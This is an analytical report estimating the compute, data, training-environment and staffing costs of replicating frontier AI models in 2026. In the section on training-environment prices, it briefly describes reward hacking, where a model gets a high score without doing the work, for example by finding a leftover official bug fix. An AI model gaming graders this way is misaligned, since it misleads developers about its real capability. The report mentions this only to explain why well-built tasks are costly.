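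If failures and large-scale tests account for most of the cost, a list of what worked saves a follower far more than the cost of the experiments behind any one item on it. Meta and DeepSeek published such lists in their technical reports, which anyone can read for free. A follower trying to match a closed model of 2026 has much less published information to use. A developer that withholds its weights but publishes its methods in detail therefore gives up some of the protection that high costs provide.

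### The estimate at one, three and ten times the final run

The size of the discount is unknown, so an estimate should cover a range. The table gives the cost of a follower's total research compute, including the final run, in millions of dollars. It uses the earlier assumptions of 35 percent utilization and $2 per H100-hour.

| Final run | 1 × final run | 3 × final run | 10 × final run |
|---|---|---|---|
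| 10^25 FLOP | 16 | 48 | 160 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 160 | 480 | 1,600 |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 480 | 1,440 | 4,800 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,600 | 4,800 | 16,000 |

The first column, like DeepSeek's $5.6 million for V3, assumes a follower that has a complete recipe and makes no mistakes, so it is better treated as a minimum than a forecast. A follower that spends ten times the cost of its final run gets no discount for following, if OpenAI's 2024 ratio is typical of the frontier. The multiple of three is a guess for a well-informed follower, and it assumes lower spending relative to final runs than at MiniMax, which spent 4.4 times their cost. A multiple between three and ten seems most likely for a company working from published methods, but no company has disclosed the research cost of copying a particular model.

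The choice of multiple affects the estimate more than anything in the final-run formula except perhaps the FLOP count. For a final run of 10^26 FLOP, the total ranges from $160 million in the first column, which a well-funded start-up could raise, to $1.6 billion in the last. At its rate of research spending in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would spend the larger sum in about seven weeks.

Experiments also take time. A follower with 50,000 H100s needs 67 days for the example run alone. If it runs the experiments on the same chips, it needs about 200 days if the total cost is three times that of the final run, and 22 months if it is ten times. Renting more chips would shorten this only up to a point, because researchers need the results of some experiments before they can design the next.

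## Dividing the cost between pretraining and post-training

The estimate so far treats a training run as a single cost. But a replicator who can download a strong pretrained model pays only for post-training. This removes most of the financial barrier if pretraining accounts for 95 percent of the cost, but leaves a large bill if it accounts for half. Post-training remains difficult in either case.

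### Why reinforcement learning costs more per FLOP

In pretraining the text already exists, so the chips can process thousands of tokens at once. In reinforcement learning the model generates its attempts one token at a time, so memory access slows the chips down. Generating many attempts in parallel raises utilization, but it stays well below the pretraining level.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives a simple way to count the FLOP for GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1. For each task, the model makes a group of attempts, and training favours those that scored better than the rest of the group. Each token in an attempt takes about two operations per active weight to generate, two more to run through a frozen reference copy of the model, and six to update the weights. The total is about ten, compared with six in pretraining.

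Generation therefore accounts for a fifth of the FLOP. But if it runs at 5 percent utilization and the other steps at 35 percent, it takes 64 percent of the chip time, and utilization across the whole stage averages about 16 percent.

Suppose that 80 percent of the example run's 10^26 FLOP goes to pretraining and 20 percent to reinforcement learning. At $2 per H100-hour, pretraining at 35 percent utilization takes 64 million chip-hours and costs $128 million, while reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilization takes 56 million chip-hours and costs $112 million. Reinforcement learning therefore uses a fifth of the FLOP but accounts for nearly half of the cost. The run costs $240 million in total, compared with the earlier estimate of $160 million, which was based on 35 percent utilization throughout.

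The table shows reinforcement learning's share of the cost under other assumptions, with pretraining utilization still at 35 percent. Denain and Wu give two ranges for the reinforcement learning stage, and the example's 10 percent is inside one and at the top of the other.

| Share of FLOP | Share of cost at 20% utilization | At 10% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 16% | 27% |
| 20% | 30% | 47% | 64% |
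| 50% | 64% | 78% | 88% |

A replicator with an equally good base model would pay $112 million for the example run instead of $240 million. If its total research compute cost three times as much as its final run, that total would fall from about $720 million to about $340 million.

A commenter on the forum post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expects Nvidia's newer servers, which link 72 chips, to speed up reinforcement learning more than pretraining. If so, an actor limited to the older eight-chip servers would be at a greater disadvantage in post-training than in pretraining.

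The formula also leaves out the cost of ordinary computers. An agent in training needs an isolated machine, called a sandbox, where it can install software, edit files and run tests. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, created 51 million sandboxes while training and evaluating Kimi K3, according to 许 (2026), in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”*. A sandbox could spend up to 98 percent of its time waiting for the model's next instruction, so Moonshot built software that freezes idle sandboxes and can restore them in as little as 49 milliseconds. Without similar software, a replicator would pay for many idle machines. It would also have to pay for the training tasks themselves.

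### What developers have disclosed

DeepSeek's reports give the clearest early figures. Post-training took about 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train V3, or 0.2 percent. In January 2025 the company released R1, which it had made by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that September that this step cost $294,000 (147,000 hours on H800 chips at $2 an hour), about 5 percent of the cost of training V3.

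V3's base model was public, so in principle anyone with $300,000 and the right methods could have done the same post-training. Like the $5.6 million figure for V3, the $300,000 excludes salaries and preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on a smaller model.

Post-training's share of the cost has risen a good deal since. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek put its post-training budget at more than 10 percent of the pretraining cost. xAI had already gone further in July 2025, when it launched Grok 4 and described reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips. The commenter on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimated that reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining for Grok 4, and possibly for GPT-5.

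Reinforcement learning at "pretraining scale" could mean that it used as many FLOP as pretraining or as many chip-hours, and the two meanings imply different costs. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost $800 million at 35 percent utilization throughout. If half of those FLOP were used for reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilization, the run would cost about $1.8 billion, 78 percent of it for reinforcement learning. If the two stages took equal chip-hours, reinforcement learning would account for only 22 percent of the FLOP, and the run would cost about $1.2 billion.

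Less information is available for 2026. Anthropic's limit of 10^26 FLOP for most of its Claude models covers pretraining and post-training together. Moonshot did not disclose how many tokens, chips or chip-hours K3's pretraining took, according to 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, so outsiders cannot calculate how K3's cost was split between the two stages.

K3 uses about 104 billion of its 2.78 trillion weights for each token. If Moonshot trained it on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, a rough estimate is that pretraining took 0.9 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $15 million to $40 million at the example's utilization and price. Someone who builds on K3 saves roughly that amount on the pretraining run, as well as the cost of the research behind it, which was probably larger.

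Reinforcement learning could plausibly account for 20 to 50 percent of the training FLOP of a frontier model in late 2026, but this is a guess based on a few disclosures, most of them from 2025.

### Equal loss, unequal capability

A cheap stage of training can still contribute a lot of capability. In December 2026, Kaplan published data comparing each model's pretraining loss with a score for the finished model, which help separate the contributions of pretraining and post-training.

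Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 50, 25 and 80 percent, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is 0.77. A perfect predictor would score zero. Developers measure loss on the base model, so it does not reflect any later reinforcement learning.

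The score comes from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The figures below come from Kaplan's charts, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
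| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text and in different units, so loss is comparable only between models from the same company. The three Claude models gained 10.5 points with no visible change in loss. OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, also at nearly the same loss.

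GPT-4.5 is the most useful case because it has the best loss of the four OpenAI models but scores below both o1 and o3. OpenAI trained it as a larger conventional model, without the heavy reinforcement learning that produced o1 and o3. It scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, so better pretraining helped, but less than half as much as the changes that led from GPT-4o to o3.

Reinforcement learning may not account for all 22 points. o1 and o3 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so users pay for part of the improvement each time they run the model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that heavier reinforcement learning, written reasoning and more computing per answer arrived within the same few months, which makes their effects hard to separate.

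*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss sets a rough lower limit on a model's capability but no upper limit. Kaplan was arguing against using loss alone to decide when developers should slow down. His point also applies to publishing weights, because a developer cannot tell from a base model's loss how capable other people's post-training will make it.

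### From Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 99 days later. The newer model also has 2.8 trillion weights, and 虎嗅's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) points out that Moonshot did no new pretraining for it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the model's gains to "substantially larger post-training compute" and to reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas at once.

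The table gives results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as collected in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

| Test | K3 | K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks on a command line) | 13% | 67% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (software security) | 58% | 95% |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47% | 52% |
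| CritPt (physics research problems) | 23% | 25% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% |

The large gains are on tasks in which the model acts, checks the result and tries again. Scores on hard questions and science barely changed, and K3.1 Pro still trails the closed models in both areas. On HLE-Diamond, a test of difficult reasoning, Moonshot measured 39.4 percent for K3.1 Pro and 65.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

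Cyberattack skill, which governments worry about, was among the abilities that improved most. On Moonshot's internal test, which allows three attempts per task, the score rose from 33.3 percent for K3 to 81.0 percent for K3.1 Pro. 박정환 (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시*, reports that Moonshot tried to limit this ability before publishing the weights by removing cybersecurity material from its training data and reinforcement learning environments, and that an earlier version trained with the material scored 90.5 percent. Removing it left more than four-fifths of the gain over K3, presumably because general skill at programming and debugging carries over to attacking software.

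박정환 also notices that Moonshot filtered the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which a developer continues training on selected text. K3.1 Pro therefore probably differs from the published K3 by more than additional reinforcement learning, and some of the improvement may come from the revised mid-training.

The case shows that K3's base model had much more capability than the first release displayed. It is weaker evidence that an outsider could have done the same, because Moonshot has published K3's weights and some of its training software but not the training data, the reward models that score attempts, or the full training pipeline. The work may also have taken longer than 99 days, since Moonshot could have begun before K3 came out.

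### Which stage is the barrier

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Raschka similarly argues that pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training lets the model use it. If so, post-training can improve a mediocre base model only so far, however much a replicator spends on it. K3.1 Pro's small gains in physics and on expert questions fit this view well.

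Pretraining has also started to improve quickly again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a trend to the losses OpenAI published for its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and an unreleased model has reached 0.225. If public base models do not keep up, a replicator who relies on them will fall further behind.

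The size of OpenAI's acceleration is uncertain, because the company measured it on a small sample of its own code and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact. Capability scores have not sped up nearly as much.

The other view is that post-training has become the main obstacle. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He infers that, with the exception of GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. During those years, a developer whose base model matched GPT-4's had most of what pretraining could offer.

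A comparison of the two leading companies suggests that post-training is also hard to copy. In a recent comment on the running LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, and asks whether Anthropic was getting the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, Anthropic needed about a year longer than OpenAI, despite having strong base models and being one of the best-funded AI companies in the world. The more common explanation for Anthropic's speed-up is that AI coding agents were helping its researchers, and the timing alone cannot show which explanation is right.

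How the cost divides between pretraining and post-training probably varies with the capability. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check an answer. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Finding flaws in software resembles the first three, because a program can test whether an attack works. For that capability, a replicator who starts with a good public base model avoids the cost of pretraining but still has to pay the considerable cost of post-training.

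Troubleshooting a laboratory experiment depends on knowledge the model must already have learned, and no program can quickly check the advice. So the quality of the base model probably still limits what a replicator can do on this kind of task.

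## Pricing the data, human feedback and training environments

Besides compute, a replicator needs text for pretraining, plus human judgements and automatically scored tasks for post-training. Much of this is free, but some items sell for thousands of dollars each.

### Web text and books

Most pretraining text comes from the public web, where crawlers download pages in bulk. Developers then strip out menus and advertising, delete duplicates and filter out poor writing. A newcomer can skip much of this work because the non-profit Common Crawl gives away its archive of web pages, and in 2024 Hugging Face released FineWeb, a filtered version with about 15 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on roughly that amount. The leading developers probably have better filters, which they keep secret.

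Fresh text is somewhat harder to get because more website owners are asking for their sites not to be crawled. Crawler operators often ignore these requests, and a replicator without a crawler can buy scraped text from data brokers, whose resale business is worth an estimated $1 billion (Pachal, 2026, *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*).

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what this text would cost if developers paid people to write it. Kandpal and Raffel assumed that people write 30 words a minute without pausing to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. That comes to about $2.14 per thousand words, or $150 for a novel. These estimates are deliberately low. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write by this method, but its 15th edition required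 an investment of $32 million, excluding printing.

They applied the rate to the training data of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. For every model, the data would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, partly because DeepSeek-V3's training run was so cheap. Paying the writers would have taken more than a tenth of annual revenue at eight of the ten developers they examined, and more than a full year's revenue at three.

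These figures show how much developers avoid paying. A replicator can copy the existing text for almost nothing, so these costs would become a barrier only if courts or legislatures required payment, and then only for developers who complied.

Kandpal and Raffel also point to collections of public-domain and freely licensed text, such as Common Corpus and the Common Pile, which contain hundreds of billions to trillions of words. A cautious developer could train on these alone, but they cover different subjects from ordinary web text, and it is less clear how to build a strong model from them.

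#### Anthropic's settlement with authors

Books provide long, edited text, but not much of it. A million books of 70,000 words each contain about 93 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of FineWeb's size.

In 2025 a US federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that training a model on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) explains that companies may therefore train on books they have legally bought. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, and another judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026).

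The settlement covers 482,460 works, so Anthropic is paying about $3,100 for each. Authors and publishers claimed 440,490 of them. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes a calculation that puts the expected payout at about $3,127 per claimed work after legal fees and expenses. Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027, and several appeals, mostly over lawyers' fees, could delay the payouts.

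If buying and scanning a book costs $30, Anthropic could have acquired every work in the settlement for about $14.5 million, roughly a hundredth of the $1.5 billion it is paying. The settlement is a penalty for piracy, so a replicator that buys its books doesn't need to budget for anything like it. The legal position could change, since dozens of other copyright cases against AI companies are undecided.

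A group that ignores copyright and is beyond the reach of American courts can download the same pirate libraries for free, so copyright does little to stop the actors that governments worry about most.

### Licensed and proprietary collections

Some text and images are behind paywalls or in private archives, and their owners sell access. The table gives reported prices for some of the larger deals. The News Corp figures come from The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp*, the New York Times figure from Quartz (2026), and the rest from the list *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)*.

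| Seller | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | over $250 million in five years |
| News Corp | Meta | up to $50 million a year |
| Reddit | Google | $60 million a year |
| New York Times | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Shutterstock (images and video) | Apple | $50 million |
| Wiley (academic publishing) | undisclosed | $23 million |

Some of these prices are higher than the cash paid. For example, OpenAI's payment to News Corp includes credits for using OpenAI's technology, according to Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*.

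Signing all six deals would cost a replicator more than $250 million in the first year, assuming Apple and Wiley's customer each paid the full amount upfront. But a replicator probably doesn't need any of them. Anthropic first paid a news publisher, the Associated Press, in November 2026, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026). By then it had been building frontier models for years without a news licence.

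Recent deals are also less about training, according to Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals (The Media Copilot, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*, 2026). Publishers increasingly sell current articles that a chatbot can look up and summarise for its users. These articles matter much less to someone who wants a model for its skill in biology or hacking than to a company running a popular product, such as Meta, which signed a multi-year deal with the magazine publisher Condé Nast in November 2026 (Davies, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*).

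Private code may be an exception. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) believe AI companies are buying failed start-ups just for their code, which they can turn into programming tasks that no model has seen.

### Human preferences and expert work

People supply several kinds of data for post-training. The best known is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that gave ChatGPT its conversational manner. As *Feeding the machine* describes it, contractors rate a chatbot's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict the ratings, then rewards the chatbot for answers that the second model rates highly. Other contractors write example answers for the chatbot to imitate, or rubrics, which list criteria for marking an answer.

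Early raters needed no special training, but judging medical advice takes a doctor. AI companies therefore hire lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs through specialist firms. Hornstein and Weinberg describe these firms' growth in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.

Mercor, one of the largest of these firms, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91 percent of it came from developers of foundation models. These figures are from a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿*. By June, Mercor's annualised revenue was $2 billion. Kourabi and Patel put the annualised revenue of its competitor Surge at close to $1 billion in January.

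Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Their average pay was $95 an hour in late 2025, according to *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor*. Together, these figures imply that customers paid around $140 an hour. At that price, 20,000 hours of expert work costs $2.8 million, which a small company could afford.

Even the largest buyers spend far less on data than on compute. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* says the documents put a year's spending on training data at $500 million and forecast a decline. OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025 and perhaps $19 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. The data spending would be about 6 percent of the 2025 figure and 3 percent of the 2026 figure. However, Mercor's growth makes the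 forecast decline look doubtful.

#### Free and automated substitutes

A newcomer can download some human data for free. Volunteers wrote and rated the conversations in OpenAssistant, and the people whose chats appear in WildChat agreed to have them collected. These datasets are useful for teaching a base model to behave like an assistant, but they contain little of the expert work that companies now pay for.

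The other substitute is AI feedback, in which a model rates the answers. In Constitutional AI, a version Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers against a written list of principles. An expert who takes six minutes to compare two answers costs the developer about $14. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price for a strong model in 2025, generating 1,000 tokens of reasoning about the same pair costs about 1.5 cents, roughly a thousand times less.

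AI feedback works best when judging an answer is easier than producing one. It is less reliable in fields where the judge model makes the same mistakes as the model in training, so a replicator still needs experts in those fields. Some companies also have models write the rubrics, but in January 2026 Kourabi and Patel found that the leading laboratories still mainly bought human-made data. Mercor's revenue since then suggests they are still buying it.

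### Training environments

A training environment gives a model a place to act, such as a copy of a website, a spreadsheet program or a folder of code. Each task has an instruction and a grader, usually a program, that scores the attempt. In a typical programming task, the model receives a code project with a bug, edits the files, and earns a reward if the project's tests then pass.

For an article in Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers. The table shows their main figures. The price of a simple website copy comes from Kourabi and Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis.

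| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product, such as Slack | $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One very complex programming task (rare) | $20,000 |

Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence. A follower that accepts a shared licence therefore pays much less for the same quality, but it cannot buy tasks that a competitor has reserved.

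Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell training environments, and older data firms such as Mercor and Surge have joined them. Kourabi and Patel think that Surge also sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that this access contributed greatly to the abilities of the two developers' late-2025 models. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese model developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

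#### Why a task costs so much

A good task is difficult to make. Its grader has to resist reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score without doing the work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might find the official fix in a later version of the code that the task's maker forgot to delete. The difficulty also has to suit the model. A model learns nothing from a task if it always fails or always succeeds, so Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent. One said that a developer might drop a task once the rate reaches about 70 percent. Leading developers therefore have to keep buying harder tasks, while a follower trying to match last year's models can use the tasks those models were trained on.

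Poor tasks also waste compute, and Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that developers should therefore pay more per task. It assumes that each attempt uses 100,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens. With 64 attempts at a time and five passes over each task, compute costs $480 per task. Mechanize expected attempts to become five times as long within a year, which would raise the cost to $2,400.

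Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It also values compute at the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4, which presumably includes a profit. A developer's cost per task could be considerably lower.

Mechanize's figure of $2,400 in compute per task gives a rough idea of how many tasks a replicator needs. At that rate, the $112 million reinforcement learning stage in the earlier example would use about 47,000 tasks. Buying them all would cost between $9 million and $93 million. At the top of that range, the tasks cost almost as much as the compute, so a replicator has a strong reason to look for free ones.

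#### Automatic and open environments

Programming tasks are the easiest to produce automatically. SWE-rebench, a public project, started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. It kept those that came with tests, had a language model work out how to install each codebase, and checked that the tests failed before the change and passed after it. This left 21,336 tasks, about 5 percent of the original pool. SWE-smith, another public project, avoids this low yield by having a model insert bugs into working code.

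DeepSeek used 24,667 programming tasks from GitHub to train V3.2. At $200 to $2,000 each, these would have cost between $5 million and $49 million to buy. A newcomer can also use open-source environments and training software from the start-up Prime Intellect.

The automatic method depends on projects that already have tests. For law, medicine or laboratory work, a developer still has to pay experts to write the tasks and the marking criteria. Even in software, a model can pass the tests with a badly designed solution.

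Leading developers evidently do not think free tasks are enough. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. That is more than six times the cost of the example 10^26 FLOP run, although Anthropic would spread it over many models. But it is small next to the $18.8 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first nine months of 2026.

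### Data from users

A company with a popular product also gets data that no one sells and that a newcomer cannot collect because it has no users. The company can see what people ask for, where they correct the model, which of the model's edits they keep and how an agent's work on a real project turned out. Kourabi and Patel say this data allowed the makers of the programming tools Cursor and Windsurf to post-train competitive models without a large laboratory's resources.

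The companies with the most users have not pulled far ahead, though, which suggests that the number of users is not decisive. DeepSeek released V3 before launching its mobile app, when hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT. Anthropic kept pace with OpenAI throughout 2024 and 2025 with a far smaller consumer audience. Google can observe how hundreds of millions of people use its documents and spreadsheets, but Kourabi and Patel thought in January 2026 that it had not yet trained its models on that behaviour, as much for internal political reasons as for technical ones.

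None of these cases is a clean test of how much user data matters. Many of Anthropic's customers were programmers, whose work gives a much clearer signal than casual conversation, so the kind of user may matter more than the number. Replicators can also partly make up for missing users by training on a rival model's outputs. User data probably helps make a model pleasant and reliable in everyday use, but there is little evidence that replicators need it to reach a particular level of skill in programming or science, where they can buy or generate tasks instead.

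### A budget for a modest replicator

The table shows two data budgets, in millions of dollars, for an organisation that wants to train one model from scratch. The lean budget relies on free and automatic sources, and the fuller one includes more purchases. Both provide 45,000 reinforcement learning tasks, close to the number calculated above.

| Item | Lean | Fuller |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and storing web text | 1.0 | 5.0 |
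| Books at $30 each (100,000 or 1 million) | 3.0 | 30.0 |
| Licences | 0 | 25.0 |
| Expert work at $140 an hour (20,000 or 200,000 hours) | 2.8 | 28.0 |
| Automatic programming tasks at $25 each (40,000 or 20,000) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Bought tasks at $1,000 each (5,000 or 25,000) | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Copies of websites and software (20 simple, or 100 simple and 10 complex) | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| **Total** | **13.2** | **118.5** |

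The prices for expert work, bought tasks and software copies come from the reports above. The quantities are guesses, as are the costs of web text, books and automatic tasks.

In the earlier example with a separate reinforcement learning stage, total research compute was about $720 million, at three times the cost of the final run. The lean data budget adds 2 percent to that, and the fuller one adds 16 percent. An actor that ignores copyright can avoid paying for books and licences, which cuts the fuller budget almost in half, to $63.5 million.

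A replicator that starts from a published base model needs only the last four items, which cost $9.2 million or $58.5 million, compared with about $340 million for compute. Mercor's chief executive similarly tells businesses in Foody (2026), *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, that they can post-train a capable open model "with a fraction of the resources required at the frontier". However, he is selling the data for doing so, and building an agent for a business's own work is much easier than matching a frontier model.

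It is uncertain whether either budget would buy frontier performance. The fuller budget spends $30 million on bought tasks and software copies, about 3 percent of what Anthropic discussed spending in a year. But some of Anthropic's money would go to exclusive rights and to subjects that a replicator may not care about. A replicator who only wants a model that can find software flaws needs a much narrower set of tasks, many of which a computer can generate. The fuller budget is probably too small for a model with broad professional skills.

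Paying for tasks also doesn't guarantee that they are good. A researcher at one laboratory told Barber and Denain that many environments on sale are useless because their makers had an AI write a buggy copy of a website. Others said that experts were fairly easy to find, but that managing them and checking their work at scale was the main bottleneck. A replicator needs staff who can spot a bad task before spending thousands of dollars of compute on it.

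## Counting the people and know-how required

A replicator also needs researchers and engineers to design the experiments, choose the data and keep the chips running. Paying them costs less than the compute. Finding people who know enough may be harder, because developers have never published a good deal of what their staff have learned.

### What staff have cost

Cottier and colleagues estimated the staff costs of four models: GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. They started from the contributors listed in each model's paper, including 25 for GPT-3, 284 for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini Ultra. For every model except Gemini Ultra, they assumed that each contributor worked between 5 and 80 percent of full time on the project, with a median of 20 percent. Median pay was $330,000 a year, including equity. At these medians, GPT-4's contributors would amount to about 57 full-time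 staff, costing $19 million a year.

By this method, staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing a model, and hardware and energy for the rest. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, which Cottier and colleagues consider unusual, partly because Google gets its own chips cheaply. The shares also depend on counting hardware at its amortized cost. Renting compute costs about twice as much, which would reduce the staff share to between 17 and 32 percent.

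Company accounts for 2025, which Epoch AI collected, fit the lower range. The last two columns of the table are calculated from its figures.

| Company | Period | Staff cost | Research compute per $1 of staff cost | Staff share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $48 million | $3.00 | 25% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $72 million | $2.50 | 28% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | under $2.9 billion | over $1.40 | under 41% |

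Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses, so $2.9 billion is an upper limit on its staff costs. That figure also covers the whole company, including salespeople and administrators whom a replicator would not need. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, so staff probably now make up a smaller share of its total costs.

As a rough budget, 150 people at $330,000 each cost about $50 million a year, or $74 million over 18 months. That adds 15 percent to the $480 million of research compute in the earlier example, which assumes a final run of 10^26 FLOP and total compute at three times the cost of that run.

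### Pay offers and team sizes

A few people cost far more than average. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a small number of senior recruits had received offers on that scale. That summer, the New York Times reported that Meta had hired a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, for about $250 million over four years. This is roughly $62 million a year, more than MiniMax spent on its entire staff in nine months.

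Meta already had money and chips, and its Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers that spring. Its offers suggest it thought it was short of the right people. They are a poor guide to what a follower has to pay, though, because Meta was competing to be among the leaders in a very large market. Someone trying to match last year's model can hire people who have read about the methods rather than the people who invented them.

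Successful followers have had fairly small teams. DeepSeek-V3's technical report lists well over 80 authors, as cited in *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026). The list for Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, has well over 100, according to the references in *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026). Moonshot's team seems to have roughly doubled by the time it released K3 a year later. Between the surnames Jia and Lin, K2 has 17 authors and K3 has 38, judging by the citation in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026). Author lists can include people who contributed little and omit people who contributed a lot, but these lists suggest teams in the low hundreds at most.

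A large company or a government could easily pay that many people. A group that has to keep its project secret would find recruiting them much harder, because it cannot advertise the jobs or tell candidates what they would be working on.

### What papers leave out

Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing a job and seldom write down. In model training, much of it is about handling failures. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A team needs software that detects a fault, replaces the machine and restarts the run from a saved copy, as well as engineers who can tell a broken chip from a bug in their own code.

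Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs because of a single obscure debugging flag. Another developer's systems will fail in different ways, so a published account of this fault would be of little use to it. It would benefit much more from hiring someone who has tracked down fifty such problems.

Other faults are mathematical, such as a sudden jump in the loss during pretraining, from which the run may not recover. Moonshot encountered unstable training while developing K2 and published a remedy called QK-clip, which limits the size of certain values in the model's attention layers (the parts that relate each token to earlier ones). According to *Kimi K2* (2025), the company then trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens without any such jumps.

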